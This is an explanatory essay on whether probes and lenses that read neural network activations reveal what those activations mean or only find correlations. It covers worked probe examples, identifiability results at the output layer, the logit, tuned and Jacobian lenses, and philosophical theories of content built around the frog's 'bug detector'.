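# Do trained probes give neural activations determinate meanings, or only find correlations?

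## Codes, probes and the five tests of meaning

A probe is a small statistical model trained to predict a property of an input from a neural network's internal activity. For example, a probe might predict the tense of a sentence's verb from the activity of a language model that has just processed the sentence. Neuroscientists do much the same with brain recordings and usually call it decoding. When a probe predicts well, people tend to say that the network "represents" or "encodes" the property. Philosophers and neuroscientists have long disputed whether good prediction justifies that description, and the dispute now extends to machine learning.

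Each layer of an artificial neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The list that a layer produces for a given input is its activation. In a large language model, it contains thousands of numbers for every word or piece of a word. The counterpart in a brain is the recorded activity of a group of neurons, such as how fast each one fires.

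An activation is a state of the system, and its content is what that state stands for, if anything. The two are easy to confuse, and a philosopher's post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, points out that interpretability researchers do so when they use the word "feature". Some well-known papers use it both for something inside the network, such as a direction or a neuron, and for something in the picture, such as fur or a dog's snout. Where the network keeps a state and what that state is about are separate questions, so answering one may not answer the other.

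### Three codes with a known rule

A code is a set of states with a stable decoding rule that some receiver applies. The rule assigns a content to each state. Codes whose rule nobody doubts are a useful starting point.

In Morse code, a dot followed by a dash stands for A. The signal doesn't resemble the letter, and the letter doesn't cause it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) calls such signs symbols, meaning that only use or convention connects them to what they stand for. Dash-dot-dash-dot is C in International Morse but was J in the older American version, so an operator trained on the wrong table would write down the wrong letter and couldn't tell from the clicks that it was wrong.

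The genetic code works without anyone having agreed on it. A cell builds proteins by reading messenger RNA three letters at a time, and each triplet, or codon, specifies an amino acid or a stop. Small molecules called transfer RNAs apply the rule by pairing with a codon at one end and carrying an amino acid at the other. Dedicated enzymes load each transfer RNA with the right amino acid. The rule is stable because a change in this machinery would alter many proteins at once, which is usually fatal. Even so, the codon UGA means "stop" in the main part of a human cell but specifies the amino acid tryptophan in its mitochondria, which have their own transfer RNAs.

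File formats show most clearly that how bits are interpreted depends on what reads them. Take the sixteen bits 0100100001101001. A text editor shows them as "Hi". An image viewer can show them as two dark grey pixels, with brightness 72 and 105 out of 255. An audio player can treat them as a single point on a sound wave, at height 18,537 out of 32,767. Each reading is correct under its own rule. Most files begin with a few bytes that identify the format, but those bytes are bits too, and they help only because programs share a convention for reading them.

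In each of these codes, a printed table, inherited molecules or a software standard keeps the rule the same from one use to the next, and someone or something other than the person studying the code applies it. Activations come with no printed table. Their natural receiver is the rest of the network, since later layers compute with the list of numbers. But nobody knows in advance whether those layers follow anything like a fixed rule from patterns to contents, so researchers build their own receiver.

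### How a linear probe works

The commonest kind of probe is linear. For a yes-or-no property its formula is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The number b shifts the total up or down, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The output p serves as the probability that the property is present.

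Suppose the property is past tense and the activation has three numbers. For "She walked home" let h = (0.5, 2.0, −1.0), and let the probe have w = (1.0, 1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. Then w·h = 0.5 + 3.0 − 0.5 = 3.0, adding b gives 2.0, and p is 0.88, which is right. For "She went home" let h = (0.5, 0.2, −1.0). The total is then −0.7 and p is 0.33, which is wrong, since a human annotator has labelled the sentence as past.

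Training corrects such errors by changing each weight by the product of a step size, the gap between label and prediction (here 0.67), and the matching entry of h. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become roughly (1.17, 1.57, 0.17), b becomes −0.67, and p for the second sentence rises to 0.52. Training repeats this step over many labelled sentences until the errors stop shrinking, and it leaves the network's own weights unchanged. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe scores each activation by how far it extends along that direction.

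*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice in language research back to 2015. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. Later layers of a network cannot add information about the input, but they can rearrange it so that a simple probe can read it. The paper illustrates why this matters by printing a photograph of a lion both as a picture and as raw bytes. Only the picture would help someone in the savannah recognize the lion. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a linear probe got 99% of images wrong at the input and 31% wrong at the last block measured.

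A probe's accuracy on its training examples is very weak evidence that it has found a real regularity. With 4,096 numbers per activation and 1,000 training sentences, a linear probe can nearly always match every label, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Researchers therefore hold back part of the labelled data and score the probe on that. A probe trained on coin-toss labels scores about 50% on the held-out sentences, while a probe that has found a real regularity keeps most of its accuracy. However, held-out data usually come from the same collection as the training data, so this test can detect memorising but not whether a regularity exists only in that collection.

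### Three claims about one result

If the tense probe scores 95% on held-out sentences, someone might conclude that the activation correlates with tense, that the network uses the activation as information about tense, or that the activation means past tense. Each claim is stronger than the one before, but papers use them interchangeably.

Of the five tests, correlation is the one that a successful probe directly supports. Some people use "represent" so broadly that correlation is enough. *Use and usability* (2026) describes this as the least restrictive concept of representation in circulation, under which a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says that much probing work assumes a strong version of this view, in which a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. Ritchie, Kaplan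 and Klein call the step from "decodable" to "represented" the decoder's dictum.

Correlation alone seems too weak a standard for representation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, but no part of the tree needs to use that information. Correlation is also symmetrical. The usual measure is mutual information, I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, and it stays the same if X and Y are swapped. If correlation were enough, tense would represent the activation just as much as the activation represents tense. Probes can also do well on networks that have learned nothing. Alain and Bengio tested a network for recognising handwritten digits while its weights were still random, and its layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

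The claim about use needs different evidence. Belinkov's main complaint is that researchers train the network and the probe in separate steps, so the probe's success doesn't show whether the network uses that information for its own task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats probing's reliance on information rather than use as its general problem.

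The use also has to be of the right kind. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines someone mopping up spilled milk with a map of Toronto. The map affects what happens, but the person isn't using it as information about streets.

The claim about meaning is stronger still, because it requires content determinate enough to exclude rival readings that fit the same data. A state that correlates with past tense probably also correlates with words ending in "-ed", with stories as opposed to recipes, and with dates earlier in the text. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that correlation alone cannot determine which of a state's many correlates is its content. Philosophers have competing theories of what fixes content.

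### The five tests

Five tests help to tell how far up this ladder a given probe has got.

*Decodability* is the test of whether a probe can predict the property from activations on examples it did not train on. It is needed because without a correlation the stronger claims have nothing to explain. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, put it on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the uncertainty about the property that the activation removes. For example, if half the sentences are in the past tense, the uncertainty about whether a given sentence is in the past tense is one bit. If a probe's average loss on plenty of held-out sentences is 0.3 bits, the activation removes at least 0.7 of that bit. A better probe might extract more, so a probe's failure does not show that the information is missing.

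*Uniqueness* requires that the data single out one decoding rule, because two rules can agree on every example in a dataset and still assign different contents. Pohl and colleagues illustrate this with a search for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples. If the experimenter uses a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green ones are not, activity that tracks colour will seem to track ripeness. The experimenter can test for this by using a variety that can be ripe while green, and checking whether the activity still predicts ripeness among green apples alone. Such a check only rules out alternative rules that somebody has thought of. Landau and Keren cite a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible accidental correlations grows with the size of the model, which suggests that the number of alternative rules grows too.

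*Stability* means that the same rule holds on new kinds of input, in new contexts and over time. A rule that breaks down outside one dataset may describe only that dataset. Researchers disagree about how much stability to require. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding treats representation as relative to a particular task. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two points in the city, and that something that counts as a representation for only one task explains too little. Pohl and colleagues note that a brain may represent something only when the task calls for it, which is a reason for leniency. That seems reasonable for brains, but it justifies leniency only when a state is inactive in a new context, not when it stays active there and correlates with something else.

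*Use* requires that later parts of the system rely on the state as a carrier of that content. This test is needed because a researcher can find a correlation that the system itself never uses. Observation alone can't show use, since activity may spill over into a region that plays no part in the behaviour and still correlate with it. The strongest evidence comes from intervention, which means deliberately changing the activation and observing what the system does. If an experimenter shifts the activation for "She walked home" towards the present tense, a model that uses it as information about tense should continue the story in the present. If the text merely turns to gibberish, the experimenter has shown that the activation affects the output but has learned little about tense. A null result is also hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the behaviour may survive the removal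 of some information if the network keeps a second copy elsewhere.

A state passes the *error* test if it can be wrong about its content and its errors have the expected consequences. A state that could never be wrong would stand for whatever caused it, and so would have no determinate content. Harding's three criteria for representation are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) turns the last of these into an experiment in which researchers copy the relevant activity from an input that has the property into the processing of one that lacks it, then check whether the model treats the second input as if it had the property.

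Yetman rejects the criterion. A driver who never leaves Toronto's highways can get around with a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly, while a driver who holds a perfect map upside down can get lost. Accuracy alone therefore explains neither success nor failure, and Yetman sees no need to include error in the definition. He may well be right about the definition, but error is still good evidence about content, because the way the highway driver gets lost after taking an exit depends on what the map shows.

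Mistakes that nobody planted are especially useful here. Suppose the probe outputs "present" for "They read the letter", in a story where the reading happened last week. If the model continues in the present tense, the state probably misrepresented the tense and the model used it. If the model correctly continues in the past tense, the probe was more likely wrong.

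## The output layer, where the decoding rule is given

The decoding rule at a language model's output is already known. A fixed calculation turns the last layer's activation into a probability, for every token (a word or a piece of one), that it comes next. The model's designers chose the form of this calculation, and the software that runs the model applies it at every step. This makes it a code in the sense of the previous section, with a receiver other than the researcher, so it is a useful case for examining how far a known rule determines what an activation means.

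### From activation to text

Let h be the last activation, after the rescaling step that most models apply to it. The model also has a matrix U, the unembedding matrix, with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Multiplying U by h gives each token a score z, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + …)

The software uses these probabilities to pick a token number, then looks the number up in a table to get a piece of text.

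Suppose h = (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three tokens, with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The logits are 2, 1 and −2. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.14, which add up to about 10.24, so the probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If the table lists the tokens as "walked", "walks" and "blue", the model gives "walked" a 72% chance of coming next.

A row of U works much like the weights of a linear probe. If there were only two tokens, softmax would reduce to the probe's sigmoid formula, and w would be the difference between the two token vectors. But unlike a probe, U was trained together with the rest of the network, and the model produces every word through it. So the decoding is perfect, and the model certainly uses what is decoded. The rule is also stable, because the same U applies to every text until someone retrains the model.

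The error test is less straightforward here, because the result depends on what content we give h. h can be wrong if its content is "the next word is probably 'walked'", but not if its content is "this model gives 'walked' a probability of 0.72", since h itself makes that true. Training scores h as a forecast of the next word. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is 0.33 if the text's author wrote "walked" and 1.33 if the author wrote "walks". When the model generates its own text, though, there is no author's word to check the forecast against, because whatever token the software picks becomes the next word.

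### What the probabilities leave open

The uniqueness test shows that different activations and token vectors can produce the same logits. If we replace h with Ah and U with UA⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix, the logits become UA⁻¹Ah, which equals Uh. For instance, if A adds the second number of h to the first, h becomes (3, 1), the token vectors become (1, −1), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and the logits are still 2, 1 and −2. The logits also stay the same for every other activation, so nobody could tell the two models apart by their output. But the angle between the vectors for "walked" and "walks" has changed from 90 to 135 degrees.

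One might worry that far more drastic changes could also leave the output alone. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that for models of this form, under one condition, they can't. The proof is short. If two models agree on every probability, they also agree on the ratio p(a)/p(b) for any two tokens a and b, and in that ratio the long sum under the fraction cancels. Taking logarithms leaves

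(u_a − u_b)·h = (u′_a − u′_b)·h′

where the dashes mark the other model. Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. If an activation has M numbers, then M pairs with linearly independent differences are enough to solve for h in terms of h′, and the solution is a single matrix that works for every text.

The condition is that such pairs exist, which requires at least M + 1 tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 768 numbers per activation and about 50,000 tokens. The toy model has two numbers and three tokens, so it only just meets the condition. Without "blue" it would not, because (2, 1) and (7, 6) would give the same probabilities, and a designer could shift activations along the line through them in any way without affecting the output.

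*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models that fail the condition and to pairs of models with activations of different lengths. In these cases, the linear relation holds only for the part of the activation that affects the probabilities. The rest can differ arbitrarily between the two models.

Both theorems assume that the two models give exactly the same probabilities, which separately trained models never quite do. Roeder and colleagues therefore compared four GPT-2 models of different sizes on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last-layer activations came much closer to being linear transformations of one another than those from three earlier layers did. That fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer.

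If a probe with weights w works on h, then a probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives identical scores on Ah. Replacing h with Ah can therefore change the probe's direction and the angles between directions, but not its accuracy. Marconato and colleagues prove something similar for probes that predict the model's own answers. In their example, a linear formula computes, from the activation after a passage, the probabilities the model would give to "yes" and "no" if the question "Is the text written in English?" came next. Provided the relevant parts of the activation affect the output, such a formula exists either for all models with the same token probabilities or for none of them.

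The output layer, then, determines a probability for each token, but not what the tokens are about. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that the result of Roeder and colleagues relates one learned representation to another, not to the real factors behind the data. Marconato and colleagues note that their mathematics would apply equally well to strings such as "1fv0sywi". If the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the one between the vectors for "lucky" and "luckiest", this reflects a proportionality between token probabilities, and any link to the superlative comes from how people write.

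To see how large the gap is, imagine a mirror image of the Earth, where people's hearts are on the right side of their bodies and "left" is the word for that side. Its inhabitants would write the same books as we do, letter for letter. (The books would be printed in mirror writing, but a token table doesn't record which way letters face.) A model trained on their books would have the same token probabilities as one trained on ours, although their word "left" means right.

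Worden (2025), in *Computers, meaning, and consciousness*, claims more generally that the information needed to decode a computer's states always lies outside the computer. In one example, two computers are physically identical, but people read a string of bits as the number N in one and as 10 to the power N in the other. The same electrical process is then addition in the first machine and multiplication in the second. Worden concludes that no computer can be conscious, which needs several further premises, but the more modest claim about decoding seems right for the output layer. The table of tokens is a separate file, and even that table gives only strings of letters, not their meanings. Theories that appeal to causes, functions or structure to supply those meanings belong in the discussion of the frog's bug detector.

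### Applying the rule to earlier layers

Since the rule at the last layer is known, it can be tried on earlier layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds an update to the activation, so the last activation is an earlier activation plus all the later updates. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens, which ignores those updates and applies the final rescaling and U directly to the earlier activation. On GPT-2, this gives a series of next-token predictions that move fairly steadily towards the model's final prediction.

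On other models it works badly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other openly available models, the top guess in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just taken in. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average guess differed from the average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

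The toy model shows one way this can happen. Suppose the activation a few layers before the end is (1, 2), and the remaining layers add (1, −1) to nearly every activation. The last activation is then (2, 1), and the model favours "walked". The logit lens leaves out this addition and gives "walks" a probability of 0.71. Belrose and colleagues also found that the pattern of variation among activations changes gradually from layer to layer, with a sharp change near the end, so a direction may have a different function in layer 5 than in layer 30. Nothing in training prevents this drift, because U acts only at the end, and a middle layer can use any arrangement of numbers that later layers can work with. The logit lens probably works at all only because layers add to a shared activation, which somewhat favours similar coordinates across layers.

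The tuned lens corrects for both problems. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues trained a matrix T and a list of numbers c so that applying the final rule to Th + c matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the toy case, c = (1, −1) would be enough. The tuned lens reduced the bias and made the guesses much more accurate. A lens trained on one layer also usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss in performance.

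But the tuned lens is also a trained probe, so we must again ask whether the model uses what the lens finds. It has one advantage over ordinary probes: it is trained to match the model's own prediction, so it isn't rewarded for learning a human label that the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues also tested it by intervention. They looked for the directions whose removal changed the lens's predictions most, then removed the same directions from the model's activations. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and they found no direction that influenced the lens but not the model. This is good evidence that the lens relies on parts of the activation that the model uses. It is weaker evidence that the middle layer already contains a prediction, because a lens trained to predict the final answer will use anything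 that helps, including information from which later layers compute that answer.

### Words that the model doesn't output

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, make this criticism of the tuned lens. When a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step, they report, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output and miss the step. Their alternative is called the Jacobian lens. For each layer they ask how a small change to the activation would change the last-layer activations at the same position and all later ones, and they average the answer over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J, and the readout is

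softmax(U · norm(Jh))

where norm is the final rescaling step. If J is the matrix that changes nothing, this is simply the logit lens. No labels are involved, and J is not fitted to the model's predictions. A high score for "spider" therefore means that an activation like this one tends, on average over many contexts, to make the model output "spider" now or later.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens applied to its middle layers gives "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how far the activation extended along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, with the replacement picked at random from the same category,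 the swap produced the answer matching the replacement in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The researchers also exchanged the answers themselves at various depths, to check whether the "spider" direction simply contains some "8", in which case exchanging it would swap the answers directly. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17% of its depth, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

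The most useful experiment on what probes find started with an ordinary probe direction for each intermediate concept, which the researchers built by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They then split each direction into a part that a few Jacobian-lens directions could account for, typically 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the small part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28%, and in just 6% when the researchers also held the relevant lens directions at their original values. So most of what the averaging picked up correlated with the concept but contributed little to how the model reached its answer.

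A model's use of a representation can also vary with the task. Given a passage in Spanish, the lens shows "Spanish" whether the model has to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it or continue the text. After the "Spanish" representation is swapped for "French", the model names French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continues the passage in fluent Spanish. A probe for "Spanish" could score equally well on all three tasks without revealing that the representation matters only for the first two.

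The Jacobian lens doesn't give a unique reading either. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so many combinations of token directions add up to the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues deal with this by looking for a combination of few directions, usually no more than 25, though they call the exact limit somewhat arbitrary. In roughly the first third of the network the readouts are mostly noise, and the basic method can't read concepts that take more than one token. Every readout is a word because the method ends with U. The ant experiment shows that later layers treat the state as something with a certain number of legs, which is more than a tendency to output a word. But the experiment can't show whether the state is about spiders or about how people write about spiders, since both readings predict the same answer for this prompt.

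### Taking the table away

All these methods depend on the table that links token numbers to text. Francesco Lässig has asked whether a network's structure could make such a table unnecessary. In *Consciousness and Unambiguous Representations*, an earlier essay, Lässig contrasts computer files, whose bits mean nothing without a format, with brain states. A state that makes someone see an apple isn't also, under another decoding, the sight of an orange. Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation as

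H(I|R)

the uncertainty that remains about the interpretation I once the representation R is known. If a neuron could equally well stand for any of ten digits, its ambiguity is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If only one digit remains possible, it is zero. The essay concedes that nobody can compute this quantity without further assumptions, since there is no list of all possible interpretations.

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) tests the idea on small networks that classify pictures of handwritten digits. Each has ten output neurons, one per digit, and each output neuron has 50 incoming weights. Lässig shuffled the output neurons so that their order no longer showed which digit each one stood for, then computed how similar each neuron's weights were to every other's, which gave a ten-by-ten table. He averaged the tables of five other networks to make a reference,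 and tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the shuffled neurons to find the one that best matched it.

In networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some hidden neurons during training, the best match identified every output neuron correctly in all ten test networks. In networks trained without dropout, it identified 38%, against 10% by chance. Lässig also trained a separate network to identify the neurons, using 800 digit classifiers as examples, and it reached about 75% with dropout and 25% without. So the similarities among output neurons carry information about which is which, and in the dropout networks this information is enough to identify them all.

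But Lässig knew the order of the neurons in the five reference networks. The procedure still depends on labels, which now come from the reference networks instead of the network under test. Without them, it could find that two networks match but could not identify which neuron represents 7. Similarly, a codebreaker can use letter frequencies to break a cipher that replaces each letter with another, but only by knowing how often each letter occurs in English. Lässig acknowledges part of this, writing that the experiments measure H(I|R,C), where C is background knowledge about the dataset, the type of network and the thing to be decoded. This measure can be zero even when there is a great deal of ambiguity without C.

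Lässig replies that the decoder discovers structure in the network, whereas a file format would impose it, and that the background knowledge may be recoverable too. A trained classifier could identify from the output weights, with 99.8% accuracy, whether a dropout network had learned digits or items of clothing. This fairly answers the objection that the matching is arbitrary. However, the classifier was also trained on labelled networks, and it had only two options. Lässig suggests that a decoder trained on many kinds of network might eventually do without background knowledge, but that decoder would have been trained with even more labels.

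The method also does no better than chance with two neurons, because they have only one similarity between them, and it is the same whichever neuron comes first. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as Lässig added neurons, because a larger table of similarities is less likely to look the same when the neurons are reordered. Relations can therefore identify a neuron only when their pattern is asymmetric enough, and the result for ten digits does not guarantee that other sets of categories meet this condition.

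The linear freedom described earlier causes a further difficulty. Suppose someone doubles the output of one hidden neuron and halves the weights that connect it to the output layer. The network will classify every picture exactly as before, but the similarities among its output neurons will change. The similarities that Lässig used therefore depend on how training happened to arrange the weights, and the digit classifications don't determine them. His own results support this, since the dropout and ordinary networks classified digits about equally well. Anyone who holds that these similarities determine what a neuron stands for must accept that two networks could classify every input identically and still differ in how definite their contents are. Lässig accepts this because he is looking for something intrinsic to the network, but it counts against his proposal for anyone who thinks content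 depends on use.

Even a perfect match is compatible with several interpretations of what a neuron stands for. If a network's trainers had swapped the labels 3 and 8 throughout, the weights would presumably still reflect the shapes in the pictures, so the matching would identify the neuron that responds to pictures of 3s, although the trainers use it to report an 8. The method shows which group of pictures a neuron responds to, but not whether the neuron stands for a number, a numeral or a pair of curves open to the left.

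## The frog's bug detector and what fixes a cell's meaning

Philosophers have argued for more than forty years over a smaller version of the question that the digit neurons raised, and their standard example is a cell in the frog's eye. Frogs hunt by sight but take only moving prey. A frog will starve surrounded by motionless food, but it will leap at a dangled scrap of meat or almost any other small moving object. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) suspected that the eye picks out certain patterns before the brain receives anything. They recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve, each of which carries the output of one retinal cell, while using magnets to slide objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the frog.

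Most of the fibres fell into four groups, one of which responded to small dark objects. A fibre in this group fires when a dark object up to about three degrees wide moves into its part of the visual field, and it keeps firing if the object stops there. A long straight edge doesn't set it off, and objects lighter than their background produce almost no response. The fibre didn't respond when Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. It fired strongly when they put a fly-sized object on the photograph and moved only the object, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They wrote that they were tempted to call these cells "bug perceivers".

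In philosophers' retellings, somebody flicks a small pellet past the frog, the cell fires and the frog snaps up the pellet. The recordings don't show that this cell's firing causes the snap, because they came from frogs lying still on a cork platform, but most of the debate assumes that it does. Whether the cell was wrong about the pellet depends on what its firing represents. The cell was wrong if the firing represents a fly, or food, but right if it represents a small dark moving thing, since a pellet is one. The firing might also represent only a pattern of light on the retina. A three-millimetre fly seven inches away covers about one degree of the visual field, and so does a two-metre cow 115 metres away, so in that case firing at the cow would also be correct.

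Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, separates two sources of this uncertainty. One is the causal chain. The fly reflects light, the light forms an image and the image excites the cell, so the cell could represent the fly, the light or the image. The other is that a single thing has many properties. The fly, for example, is small, dark, nutritious and not poisonous.

### The disjunction problem

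The simplest theory of content is that a state represents whatever causes it. This makes error impossible, because an error would be a state caused by something it doesn't represent. If a pellet makes the cell fire, the cell represents "fly or pellet", so firing at the pellet is correct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logician's word for an "or" statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that explaining error and explaining content are the same task, because a state can't have the content "fly" unless something excludes pellets.

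The frog's ancestors never met a pellet, so "fly or pellet" fits their history as well as "fly" does, and so does "fly or flying pig". Artiga, following Kim Sterelny, treats contrived disjunctive properties like these as a general philosophical puzzle that theories of content needn't solve. The more serious rivals to "fly" are "food", "small dark moving thing" and "pattern on the retina", because each helps explain why frogs have the cell.

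Artiga objects to the possible answer that the cell represents all of them at once, because a theory should give plausible contents as well as determinate ones. A theory on which every mental state represents "today is Tuesday", an example Artiga borrows from the philosopher Karen Neander, would be determinate but useless.

### Theories based on causes

Fred Dretske's theory starts from information. A state R indicates a condition C if

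P(C|R) = 1

as long as the surroundings are normal. Suppose that flies cause 95 out of every 100 firings in a pond and drifting seeds cause the other five. The probability of a fly, given a firing, is 0.95, so the firing doesn't indicate a fly. It does indicate a small dark moving thing.

If R indicates C, R never occurs without C, so indication leaves no room for error. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, because things can fail to perform their functions. The frog's cell raises two problems for this proposal. If the cell also fired in response to seeds, it never indicated flies, so evolution can't have selected it for indicating them. And if evolution selected it for indicating small dark things, it also selected it for indicating the light patterns through which it detects them.

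Dretske saw the second difficulty himself, in bacteria that carry tiny magnets. In their home waters the magnets pull them down towards oxygen-free mud, where they thrive, but someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. That looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. In 1986 Dretske suggested that only a creature that can learn new ways of detecting a thing can represent the thing itself, because no fixed list of patterns then covers every way the creature could detect it. The frog inherits this cell's wiring, so under that requirement the cell has no determinate content. The requirement seems too strict, because it would also exclude inborn human perception, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content.

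Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, compares causal connections. The cell represents flies if pellets set it off only because flies do, and not the other way round. But if flies turned white, they would stop setting off the cell while dark pellets still would, so the pellet connection doesn't depend on the fly connection. If small dark moving things in general stopped setting off the cell, flies and pellets would both stop. So the cell represents small dark moving things, and Fodor accepted that the frog makes no mistake about the pellet.

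By the same reasoning, Fodor's test also implies that the cell represents the dark spot on the retina rather than the small dark thing that casts it. If small dark things stopped casting dark spots, a projected spot would still set off the cell, but if dark spots stopped setting it off, small dark things would too. Fodor could answer that people detect a cow in many ways, so no single pattern underlies the rest, but this cell has only one way of detecting anything. His theory also applies only to an "intact" perceiver, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this seems to bring in the idea of normal functioning, which other theories start from.

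### Theories based on function

In teleosemantics, content depends on biological function, usually understood as whatever a part did in the past that led to its selection. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make thumping sounds, though it does both. A heart that can't pump still has that function, which is how the theory allows for error.

Both the mechanism that produces a signal and the one that responds to it have functions. *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with monkeys' calls, where one monkey produces the call and others "consume" it by acting on it. Ruth Millikan looks to the consumer to determine what a signal represents. In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. Its snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so on Millikan's theory the signal represents frog food. The theory deals well with the causal chain because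 it rules out light on the retina, which helps cause the signal but never fed a frog.

It deals less well with the fly's many properties. Artiga points out that the fly's small size, nutritional value and lack of poison each help explain why snapping succeeded. One critic argued that an infection in the fly or a crow nearby could also have kept the frog from benefiting, so the content may have to be "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

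Paul Pietroski raised a different objection using imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy it, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, although a kimu would readily run into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. She argues that a state needn't represent what causes it, since otherwise animals couldn't represent food as nourishing, because nourishment is invisible.

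Neander instead bases the cell's meaning on the system that produces its signal. The frog's visual system evolved to respond to size, darkness and movement, so on her view the cell represents a small dark moving thing. This fits vision science better, since vision scientists generally hold that a visual system represents visible features before hidden ones. A drawback is that a frog could fill its stomach with pellets and starve without ever having misrepresented anything.

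### Maps, tasks and glosses

Other philosophers think that a state gets its content from its place in a structure, as a dot on a map does. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that a structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states match relations among the things. The frog's visual system has an obvious one. The fibres are jumbled in the optic nerve, but Lettvin and colleagues found that they end in the brain as an orderly map of the retina. A fibre's place on that map matches a direction in front of the frog.

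Roger Sperry had shown in the 1940s that frogs use this map. He rotated a frog's eye 180 degrees, and once the optic nerve had regrown, the frog struck downwards at a lure above it. Because the rotation predicts this error, the error is good evidence that the firing represents where something is. It doesn't show what the thing is, because a fly and a pellet can be in the same place.

Correspondences are also very easy to find. Williams imagines that distances among states of a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids, because the match doesn't help explain how the frog catches food. Most structural theorists therefore require that the system exploit the correspondence, meaning that later processing must respond to the relations among internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well those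 relations match the ones outside.

That requirement needs a standard of success, which Nicholas Shea's account provides. He counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to stabilise the behaviour in the past, through natural selection, through learning from feedback or by keeping the system in existence. Frogs still snap at small dark things because many of these were flies or were nutritious in the past, so a frog that swallows a pellet fails at its task. This result is close to Millikan's and shares a weakness with it, because Williams gives "flies" and "nutritious objects" as alternatives without choosing between them.

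Frances Egan doubts that theories like these can succeed. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, an online discussion, Egan writes that no version of the informational or teleological theories is enough to pick out the fine-grained, determinate content that people assume mental representations have. On Egan's view, the scientific account of the cell is an account of what it computes, here a rate of firing from a changing pattern of light. "Food" and "small dark thing" are glosses that a theorist adds for a purpose. (Heemskerk's reply to Egan belongs with the face cells of monkeys.)

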